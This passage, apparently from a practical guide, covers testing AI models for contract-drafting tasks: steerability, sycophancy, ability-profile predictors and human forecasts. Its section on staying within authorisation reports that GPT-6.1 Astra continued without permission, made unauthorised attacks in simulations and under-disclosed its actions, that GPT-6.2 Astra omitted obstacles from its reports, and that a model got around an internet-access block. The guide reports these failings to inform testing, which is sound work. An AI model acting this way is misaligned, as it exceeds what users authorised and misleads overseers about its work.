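Larger models came closer to the amount requested. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and even the best model had a median of 0.718. A rewrite with that score moves about as far in other directions as in the requested one.

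Part of this movement comes from models changing all three requested qualities, but in the wrong proportions, which also worsens the orthogonality score but isn't a side effect in the everyday sense. In a simpler experiment with two scales and one requested change, Llama 3.1 8B had an average orthogonality of only 0.147. But this figure looks better than it should, because the model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

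Texts that are harder to read are usually more formal, and Llama 3.3 70B raised formality when asked only to raise difficulty. Its median error was 0.404 when a request asked for both to rise or both to fall, and 0.535 when it asked for one to rise and the other to fall. A company that wants formal letters that are easy to read is asking for the combination that is harder to get right.

More detailed prompts brought the size of the change closer to what was requested, but side effects remained severe with every prompt that Chang and colleagues tried, including one that said not to change anything else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could produce good rewrites, but not consistently. Choosing the best one requires a way to measure them.

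Training the small model with the steering error as a penalty helped more, cutting its average error from 0.300 to 0.119 in the experiment with two scales. Orthogonality stayed about the same, at 0.160. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the numbers may be out of date, but the distinction between missing the target and changing something else is useful for testing any model.

### Different wordings of the same rule

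Two people at the company may phrase a rule differently and get different letters. Rabanser and colleagues include robustness to rewording among their twelve measures of reliability. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested the effect of rewording on rules that require an exact count. One "avoid" wording lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a plain positive wording, but another "avoid" wording made little difference.

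The word itself was therefore not the main problem. In tests on nine models, a longer positive wording lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and a positive wording that named the rule's target later lowered it by 18.2 points. Short rules that name their target early seem safest, though the tests covered only one narrow kind of rule.

Bans can also backfire by mentioning the thing they forbid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how instructions such as "do not say Paris" change the probability of the forbidden word. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, but also in 13% of the cases where the model avoided it. Mentioning the word therefore accounts for at most a minority of the failures.

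Even the position of the rules can matter. Many products let a company put standing instructions in a system prompt, separate from the user's message. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, the choice between the system prompt and the user's message had a clear effect on four of the five models, but the better place varied by model. A company that changes models may therefore need to retest a prompt that worked well with the old one.

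### When a model is too easy to steer

Suppose a manager writes, "As this contract requires 30 days' notice, please draft the cancellation letter," but the contract requires 120 days. A model that does exactly as asked will write a clear, polite letter with the wrong notice period. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and a model that does this is too steerable.

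Training can encourage a model to go along with a mistaken request. In most training examples the request makes sense, so the best response is to carry it out. People comparing two answers may also prefer the one that agrees with them, especially if they don't know they are mistaken. A model trained on those choices will agree more often.

Eliav measured sycophancy with questions about an invented universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. The models received up to 512,000 tokens of description, then a question that contained a false claim. They accepted the claim at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. In 5,760 attempts, they never made up facts about things the text didn't mention. Some models refused to answer most questions when the input was close to the limit of their context windows.

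This is encouraging, but even 8.3% would produce about 33 wrong letters if managers made such a mistake in all 400 requests. The test may also be easier than office work, because the false claim came in a single question, while a manager may have repeated it throughout a conversation. Eliav cites a study of 38 users by Jain and colleagues (2026), which found that models agreed more with users' earlier opinions as the models accumulated more conversation and stored information about them.

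The opposite fault also wastes the company's time. A model that disputes correct statements, or asks for proof of each one, leaves the manager with more work than before.

### Staying within what the user authorised

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, in internal tests the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used external tools when this could be unsafe.

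Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also did not accurately disclose all its actions in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

At the same time, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. The two results may be connected. A model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because someone wanted the model to stop. Jain told the Journal that finding the right balance remains difficult.

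None of these reports includes a failure rate, and OpenAI ran the tests itself, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. But the decision shows that a more capable model can be less reliable than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. A higher score on difficult tasks is therefore no evidence that a new model will stay within its limits as well as the old one did.

Greater ability doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

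GPT-6 Astra did much worse on another test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model made unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated security exercises, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exercises ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, a score of zero on one test of scope doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations.

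OpenAI then paused and later resumed training its most capable models before releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* links the pause to an incident in which a different model got around a block on internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

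OpenAI says that documents from GPT-6.2 Astra follow users' directions more closely. But according to the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In step four, such a model might write a letter that follows every drafting rule but fail to mention that one page of an amendment was unreadable.

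### Testing the twelve drafting rules

To check steerability for a step, the company can proceed as follows.

1. Score each rule separately, with all the rules in the prompt.
2. Reword the instructions and run the same files again.
3. Put two rules in tension and see which one the model keeps.
4. Add a false premise to the request.
5. Include cases in which the model should stop and ask.

The company should also use software to enforce any rule that software can check. The next table applies this to step four, using invented rules and results. The company has tested the model on 56 files. In six of them, the amendments conflict or an amendment is unsigned. The model should draft a letter for the other 50.

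| Rule | Kept | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the supplier's name and contract number from the register | 50 of 50 | Software |
| State the notice period and its clause number | 49 of 50 | Lawyer |
| State the last day to give notice and the day the contract ends | 48 of 50 | Lawyer, with dates calculated by software |
| Ask the supplier to confirm receipt in writing | 50 of 50 | Software inserts a fixed sentence |
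| Give no reason for cancelling | 49 of 50 | Person |
| Use no more than 250 words | 41 of 50 | Software |
| Keep a formal, neutral tone | 50 of 50 | Person |
| Write dates in the form "2 March 2027" | 50 of 50 | Software |
| Don't use the word "breach" | 49 of 50 | Software |
| If the contract requires registered post, say so above the address | 12 of 14 | Person |
| If the contract names a contact, address the letter to that person | 20 of 20 | Person |
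| If amendments conflict or one is unsigned, ask a manager and don't draft | 3 of 6 | Person |

If failures are independent, these rates imply that the model keeps all nine rules that apply to every letter about 74% of the time. If software enforces the word limit and the ban on "breach", the figure rises to about 92% with the same model. The word limit causes most of the failures, which the company would also want to know before dropping any of the rules.

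The software can count the words and, if a letter is too long, send it back to the model with a message such as "This letter has 268 words and the limit is 250." A second attempt often helps, because many failures don't happen on every attempt. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval and found that the rate of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts was more than 20% higher than the rate of succeeding on a single attempt. If a model follows a rule 98% of the time and its two attempts are independent, a check and one retry raise this to 99.96%. Each rule needs about that rate for 99.5% of letters to be entirely right.

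The retry may cause a new error, since a model that shortens a letter may cut the deadline. The software should check every rule again and compare the dates, amounts and clause numbers in the two versions. A person should look for changes in meaning, because a request for a softer tone can turn "we are cancelling the contract" into "we are considering cancelling the contract". If the second attempt also fails, the letter should go to a person.

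To test rewording, the company can run the same 50 files with "Use no more than 250 words", "Keep the letter to 250 words or fewer" and "The letter must not exceed 250 words". It should check the letters against all the rules, since rewording one rule can affect how well the model follows another. A difference of one or two letters out of 50 may be chance. If one wording does much better, the company should keep it and stop staff from rewriting it for each request.

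To test how the model handles conflicting instructions, the company can cut the limit to 60 words in a few runs, which leaves too little room for the required content. A model that favours rules that can be checked by counting may then leave the deadline out of the letter. The company would probably prefer a longer letter with a note that it exceeds the limit, and should say so in the instructions: "If the required content doesn't fit, exceed the word limit and tell me." It can then rerun the test to see whether the model follows this priority.

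The false premise should be one that a busy manager might believe, such as last year's notice period. The model passes if it points out the mistake and uses the correct period, or asks which one applies. It fails if it uses the manager's period. It also fails if it uses the correct period without mentioning the mistake, because the manager will go on believing the wrong one. A few requests should contain a surprising but true statement, to catch a model that disputes anything unusual.

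The last result in the table is the most serious. The model should have asked a manager about six files, but it drafted letters for three of them instead. Six cases are too few to estimate the failure rate well, but three failures are enough to show that the company can't rely on the model to ask. An average over all twelve rules would hide this problem because this rule applies to so few files.

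Step three lists the amendments, so the company can add a column for signatures and have software keep any file with an unsigned amendment from reaching the model. Conflicts between amendments are harder to detect automatically, so the company needs more test cases for them.

The company should also count how often the model asks about the 50 clear files, because a model that asks about every file would pass all six cases without saving any work. The company should compare what the model reports with what it did, for example by including a file with a missing page. In the same runs, the company can connect a dummy mailbox and check that the model drafts the letter without sending it, though in real use it is safer not to give the model the ability to send anything at this step.

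## Forecasting success from a profile of abilities

The company has now checked step four for missing knowledge, long files and ignored instructions, but these three separate results don't combine into a success rate. Some researchers try to forecast success directly by rating a task's demands and a model's abilities on the same scales and comparing them.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with the example of a high jumper. If an athlete can clear two metres, you can expect her to fail at three, even if nobody has ever set the bar that high for her. You can predict much less from knowing that she has succeeded in 85% of her jumps, unless you also know how high the bar was each time. A model's average test score has the same weakness, because it depends on how hard the questions were.

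A step makes several demands at once, so the comparison needs a scale for each ability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Ability | Model's level | Demand of a contract with one plain notice clause | Demand of a contract with six amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding details in a text | 4.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Working with numbers | 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of law | 4.3 | 2 | 3 |

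The model's abilities are more than two levels above every demand of the plain contract. When the contract has six amendments, the model's ability to find details is barely above the level required, so the company should expect most failures there.

### How ADeLe rates a question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces a set of such scales called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level.

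Eleven of ADeLe's rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, with law under applied sciences. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Both factors can distort a test score, because a model may answer a common question correctly only because it saw the answer in training, and it may fail a set of ten easy sums because it has ten chances to make a mistake. ADeLe also records how hard it is to guess the right answer.

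The levels don't depend on which models take the test. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie each level to the number of people needed for a 95% chance that at least one gets the answer right. That number is ten for level 1, 100 for level 2 and 1,000 for level 3.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and settled their differences. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that GPT-4o applies the scales much as people do. It doesn't show that the scales capture what makes a question hard for a language model, which has to be tested by checking how well the ratings predict failures.

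The ratings also show what existing tests measure. One civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable skill in nearly every other ability. Microsoft's article on the research, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. A company that picks a model by its score on a test of "legal reasoning" should therefore look at the questions first.

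### From test results to an ability level

To find a model's level for one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science.
2. They group these questions by level and calculate the model's success rate in each group.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.
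4. They take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 questions. It answered 62% of them correctly. If the test had had many more questions at the hardest level, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

At a demand equal to its ability, a model fails half the time, so a company that needs 99.5% success has to look for tasks with demands well below that level. How far below depends on how steeply the success curve falls as demand rises. For finding details in a text, the curves were steep for all 15 models tested, so the models usually succeeded when demands were well below their ability and usually failed when demands were well above it. For knowledge of social science, the curves were flatter. Models failed some easy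 questions and got some hard ones right, so the comparison with a high jumper works less well for such abilities.

The profiles also show how model size and reasoning training affect different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason before answering did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. If step four fails because the model overlooks the relevant clause, a reasoning model may help more than a larger one.

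### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor takes a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessing score, and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and trains in about four seconds on a laptop.

They compared it with two predictors that use the wording of the question instead of ratings. One was a random forest that worked from lists of numbers representing the words. The other was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they trained further to predict success, which took 300 GPU hours for each model.

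A good predictor needs discrimination and calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right than to those it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Calibration means that the forecasts match actual success rates. For example, the model should succeed on about 80% of the questions with a forecast of 80%. Calibration is measured by the average gap between the forecast and the actual success rate.

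The predictors were tested on three sets of questions, in order of increasing difficulty: new questions from tasks in their training data, questions from tasks not in that data, and questions from a benchmark (a published test) that was entirely absent from it. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
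|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | Discrimination | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word representations | Discrimination | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained language model | Discrimination | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings | Calibration gap | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Word representations | Calibration gap | 3.2 points | 4.7 points | 11.4 points |
| Trained language model | Calibration gap | 4.3 points | 7.5 points | 12.1 points |

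On familiar tasks, the trained language model distinguished successes from failures as well as the ratings did. The ratings did better than the model as the questions became less familiar, and their probabilities were more accurate throughout. This is probably because the other two predictors learned which words went with failure in particular tests, and those words didn't predict failure well in other tests.

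Contract review would be a new task for any such predictor, so the last column is probably the best guide for the company. Even those figures may overstate how well a predictor would work for a strong model. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the battery has too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so this problem has probably grown unless someone has added harder questions.

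### What 88% accuracy means for one step

Microsoft reports in an article that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The article doesn't explain how this figure was calculated. In the 2025 paper, the discrimination scores for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. A discrimination score measures how well the predictor ranks pairs of questions, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of its forecasts are correct.

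Even if 88% of the forecasts are correct, that figure is not the chance that the model will do step four correctly, and it doesn't determine how many errors the company will get. If the model would draft 340 of the 400 letters correctly, two predictors that are each right about 352 contracts could still leave the company with very different numbers of errors.

| Forecast and result | Predictor A | Predictor B |
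|---|---|---|
| Predicts success, and the letter is right | 299 | 334 |
| Predicts success, but the letter is wrong | 7 | 42 |
| Predicts failure, but the letter is right | 41 | 6 |
| Predicts failure, and the letter is wrong | 53 | 18 |
| Correct forecasts | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong letters among predicted successes | 2.3% | 11.2% |

Predictor B is hardly better than a program that always predicts success, which would be right 85% of the time. Predictor A is useful because it catches most of the bad letters, but its error rate of 2.3% is still more than four times the 0.5% the company set for step four.

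A predictor that is accurate on average over many tasks can still be wrong about a single kind of step. If the rubrics omit something that makes amendments hard for this model, the predictor may be wrong about every contract with amendments, so its errors may be concentrated in those contracts rather than spread evenly over the company's 400 files.

Calibration errors of two to four percentage points matter little when the company is choosing between a model that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 90%. But a predictor with errors of that size can't reliably distinguish a 99.5% success rate from a 97% one. Over 400 contracts, that is the difference between two wrong letters and twelve.

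### Handing over only the contracts likely to succeed

A predictor can still be useful if the company doesn't have to give the model every contract. The company can rank the contracts by the model's predicted chance of success, give the model those at the top and leave the rest to a lawyer. Raising the cut-off usually lowers the error rate on the contracts the model handles, but leaves more for the lawyer.

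An accuracy-rejection curve shows this trade-off by plotting the model's accuracy on the remaining items against the share rejected. PredictaBoard, a testing framework by Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses these curves. It evaluates a model together with the method of predicting its performance, as Zhou and colleagues explain. In this invented example, the company has tested two models, each with its own predictor, on all 400 contracts.

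| Contracts handed over | Wrong letters, model A | Error rate, model A | Wrong letters, model B | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 40 | 10% | 60 | 15% |
| Top 300 | 18 | 6% | 6 | 2% |
| Top 200 | 6 | 3% | 2 | 1% |
| Top 100 | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes overall. But if the company accepts a 2% error rate, it can hand over 300 contracts to model B and only about 100 to model A, because model B's failures are easier to foresee. If the limit is 0.5%, only the last row for model B qualifies, and 100 contracts without an error are too few to show that the true rate is that low.

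The company should choose the cut-off on one set of contracts and check it on another, because a cut-off may look good on the first set only by chance. It also needs files with known answers to draw the curve, so it still has to run trials, even though the method reduces the number of letters people have to check in use.

Training a predictor also requires results, and a small company may not have many. Two earlier projects described in the supplement suggest ways around this. In one, a small language model predicted a larger model's mistakes well enough to reject nearly half of them. In the other, predictors used results from several models, so each new model had to answer fewer test questions. All these predictors are separate from the model they assess, while other methods use the model's internal activity or ask it how confident it is.

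### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Any forecast from a profile has to combine several comparisons. Sometimes a strength can make up for a weakness. If you can't see a friend's face clearly, you may still recognise her voice. In other cases the weakest ability decides the outcome. For example, someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned to use the controls.

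Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can represent either case or anything in between. For each ability, they subtract the demand from the model's level:

margin = ability − demand

A positive margin means that the model exceeds the demand. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra level of demand multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. Abilities that the task doesn't need drop out. The formula then combines the remaining margins into a score, z, in one of two ways:

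- average: z = α + the average margin
- soft minimum: z = α − (1/τ) × ln(the average of e^(−τ × margin))

The score gives the chance of success:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The intercept α shifts all forecasts up or down, and τ (tau) sets how much the weakest ability counts. The soft minimum approaches the average margin as τ approaches zero, and the smallest margin as τ grows.

For example, suppose step four makes four demands, and α is zero. The ratings are invented.

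| Ability | Model's level | Demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of facts | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Combining information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The forecast for the same model and contract depends heavily on how the margins are combined. The average margin is 2, which gives an 88% chance of success. With τ set to 1, the average of e^(−margin) is about 0.73, so z is 0.31 and the chance is 58%. If only the weakest ability counts, z is −1 and the chance is 27%.

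The choice of rule also affects which ability the company should improve. The next table shows what happens if the company finds a model whose language or planning ability is two levels higher.

| Rule | Original model | Better language | Better planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 58% | 58% | 88% |
| Weakest ability only | 27% | 27% | 73% |

The two improvements help equally under the average rule, but better language barely helps under the other two rules because the model's planning ability limits its success.

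Step four seems closer to the weakest-link case, because a model that writes well and knows the law will still produce a useless letter if it puts the amendments in the wrong order. But if the step made a fifth demand that the model exceeded by four levels, the soft-minimum forecast would rise from 58% to 63%, even though an extra requirement can't make a step easier. The forecast rises because the formula averages over the number of demands, so the company should leave out trivial demands when using it.

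### Profiles of six systems

Prunty and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, applied the formula to 19,535 test questions. They wrote rubrics for 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate each question. The two models' ratings barely matched for two abilities (attention and self-control, and remembering to carry out a plan later), so the researchers dropped them. They grouped the other 16 into eight broader abilities because many tended to be needed for the same questions.

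They then tested six systems from Google and OpenAI and worked out which ability levels best explained each system's pattern of right and wrong answers. Many combinations of levels can explain the same answers, so the result for each ability is a range, not just a single number.

To check the method, the researchers simulated 20 systems with known abilities. With τ at 1, the correlation between the true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 over the eight abilities, and the lowest was 0.76. With the plain average, the mean correlation was 0.79 and the lowest was 0.61, so they chose a τ of 1 for the real systems. But they used the same formula to create the simulated answers and to analyse them. The simulation shows that the method can recover abilities if tasks follow the formula, but it doesn't test whether real tasks do.

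The simulation also showed that test results alone can't determine a system's overall level, because raising every ability by one level and lowering α by one leaves all the forecasts unchanged. The correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when each simulated system had its own α, but rose to 0.98 when they all shared one. The levels therefore show how the six systems compare with each other, and they may shift if someone adds a seventh.

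### Why a suitability score is not a success rate

Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees to estimate the demands of real work. After excluding incomplete and careless responses, they had answers from 410 people in six kinds of job. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and administration. For each activity, they chose five abilities for an imaginary robot helper and divided 100 points among those abilities.

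These points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires. Planning may be equally important for a contract with one amendment and a contract with six, but the second needs more of it. The researchers explain that rating the demands of real work would be impractical for most organisations because they would have to rate large numbers of individual tasks.

They calculate a system's suitability for an activity as an average of its abilities, weighted by importance. If the company weighted language and knowledge at 30% each, and planning and combining information at 20% each, the model in the example would score 4.7 for every contract. If a simpler contract lowered the planning demand from 3 to 1, the soft minimum forecast would rise from 58% to 88%, but the suitability score wouldn't change.

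Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order of the systems barely changed between activities, partly because employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities regardless of the activity. A company could use such scores to decide which models to try first, but it would learn little about whether the best one is good enough for a particular step. Prunty and colleagues state that the scores don't give a probability of success. They compare the scores to an aptitude test that helps an employer shortlist candidates, who still have to complete a probationary period.

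There are other reasons for caution. People can't easily observe their own thinking, so employees may have overlooked abilities they use automatically. A language model may also do a task differently from a person and need different abilities. And the researchers tested the models without the tools and external notes that companies often give them.

### What the three checks leave out

The profiles offer a way to test whether knowledge, working memory and steerability cover the main reasons a step might fail. The table gives the average, lowest and highest level of each ability among the six systems. The last column matches the abilities to these three properties only roughly, because the Cambridge researchers didn't define the abilities with those properties in mind.

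| Ability | Average | Lowest | Highest | Closest property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5.6 | 3.0 | 6.3 | Knowledge |
| Understanding other people | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 | None |
| Language | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 | Steerability, in part |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 | Working memory, in part |
| Remembering earlier events | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 | Working memory, in part |
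| Planning and imagining actions | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | None |
| Reasoning about how actions and objects produce results | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2.1 | None |
| Keeping track of things that are out of sight | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 | None |

None of the three properties corresponds to any of the three weakest abilities. Most of the systems were strong in knowledge and language, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was much weaker on facts and GPT-5-nano on language. Every system was weak at planning except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 4.3. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was poor at reasoning about objects and actions.

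The size of these differences is less certain than it appears in the table. The systems correctly answered 57% of the questions that required planning and 59% of those that required facts, so the gap between 2.0 and 5.6 comes largely from how the formula divides failures among the abilities. A level 3 demand for planning also isn't necessarily as hard as a level 3 demand for facts. The evidence for a difference is strongest for keeping track of things out of sight, where accuracy was only 46%. None of the six systems is among today's leading models, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that planning can improve quickly.

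But whatever the exact levels, the three checks don't cover the date arithmetic in step four or keeping track of things in step six, which lists the goods each side must return. Both steps could therefore pass all three checks and still fail. In step six, for example, a model might leave out a machine that the supplier lent in the first year because no later document mentions it.

The company can look for such problems by adding to its record what the model has to work out at each step. For step four, this includes the order of the amendments and the last day to give notice. The company can then test the model on each of these separately, using a short prompt that contains all the facts and one simple instruction.

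Software can often supply an ability the model lacks, as when it calculates the dates in step four. In step six, the model doesn't have to keep track of borrowed goods because there is a running list of them. Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about programs that monitor a situation in the background for a model.

Ability profiles measure what a model can do but not how it tends to behave. A profile with high levels in every ability wouldn't have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without permission. Prunty and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies such as persistence, consistency and willingness to take risks. Until such scales exist, the company needs its own tests of steerability.

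### How fixing one property can weaken another

The three properties also affect one another. If the model doesn't know the legal minimum notice period, the company can let it search for the answer, but the extra pages can overload its working memory.

The soft minimum can show roughly when this is worthwhile. Suppose the company gives the model an invented margin for each property, again with τ = 1 and α = 0.

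| Situation | Knowledge | Working memory | Steerability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know the rule | −1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Same model with search | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| Same model with the rule in one line | 3 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Model knows the rule fairly well, no search | 1 | 2 | 2 | 82% |

Search helps the model that doesn't know the rule, but one line from a lawyer helps more because it adds almost nothing to the input. For the model that already knows the rule fairly well, search lowers the chance of success from 82% to 79%. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because nobody has measured these margins for contract review.

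Other remedies have side effects too. When sources conflict, the company can add instructions on which takes priority, but each instruction gives the model another rule to follow. Splitting a long file reduces the demand on working memory, but the model then needs enough legal knowledge to recognise which clauses to copy out.

Strength in one ability can't always make up for weakness in another. Supplying a rule can make up for missing legal knowledge, but if the model overlooks an amendment, it can't use legal knowledge to work out what the amendment says. The company should therefore start with the weakest property, make one change at a time and rerun all three checks after each change.

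## How well people and models forecast success themselves

Building an ability profile takes thousands of rated questions. A manager can get a forecast with almost no effort by guessing whether the model will get step four right, or by asking the model whether it can do the step.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Models' abilities are uneven, so inferring from one success that a model will succeed elsewhere is risky. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

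For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. The model predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Users soon find that the first model fails at everything except arithmetic, so they give it only arithmetic and get no errors. Users who see the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equally many of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

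To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's predicted expectations matched the answers of eight models. The score falls when people expect too little or too much of a model, and the weight of each error depends on how sure a person wants to be before using the model. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for someone who needs only a 50% chance of success, but the worst (0.379) for someone who needs 99%. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best score at 99% (0.392). People have more reason to be optimistic about a model that answers more questions correctly, including about the questions it will get wrong.

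The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the models are now old. The scores also come from simulated expectations after a single question, whereas real users see many answers. The more useful finding is that all eight models scored below 0.4 at the 99% threshold. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so people would have given the model, on average, about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The company's threshold for step four is about 99%, so it can't rely on a manager's impression from a few good letters.

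### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People might forecast better in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

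| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need about 46 minutes with it but needed about 71. After the study, they still believed AI had cut the time to 48 minutes. Doing the work hardly changed their estimate, probably because someone who does a task with AI doesn't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

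The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other developers, other projects or later tools. METR (2025) was much more confident that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows developers down.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

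METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks AI probably saves more time than the experiment measured.

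The developers wrongly expected AI to help in 2025, but a company that permanently ruled it out because of the slowdown would probably be making a mistake now. Staff estimates of time saved can't establish on their own whether AI helps, because people have difficulty answering such quantitative questions accurately, as METR (2026) notes in a survey from May. METR still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence.

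Both trials concern speed, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined whether people notice errors. Participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained a silent defect, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the result met all the requirements. Of the 43 failed tasks with a valid rating, 34 were rated 4 or 5. Participants saw the results of their first round, but there was no evidence that their confidence became more accurate in the second. Time spent on the task was more informative than confidence, as people who caught the defect had spent much longer.

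### When people expect too little

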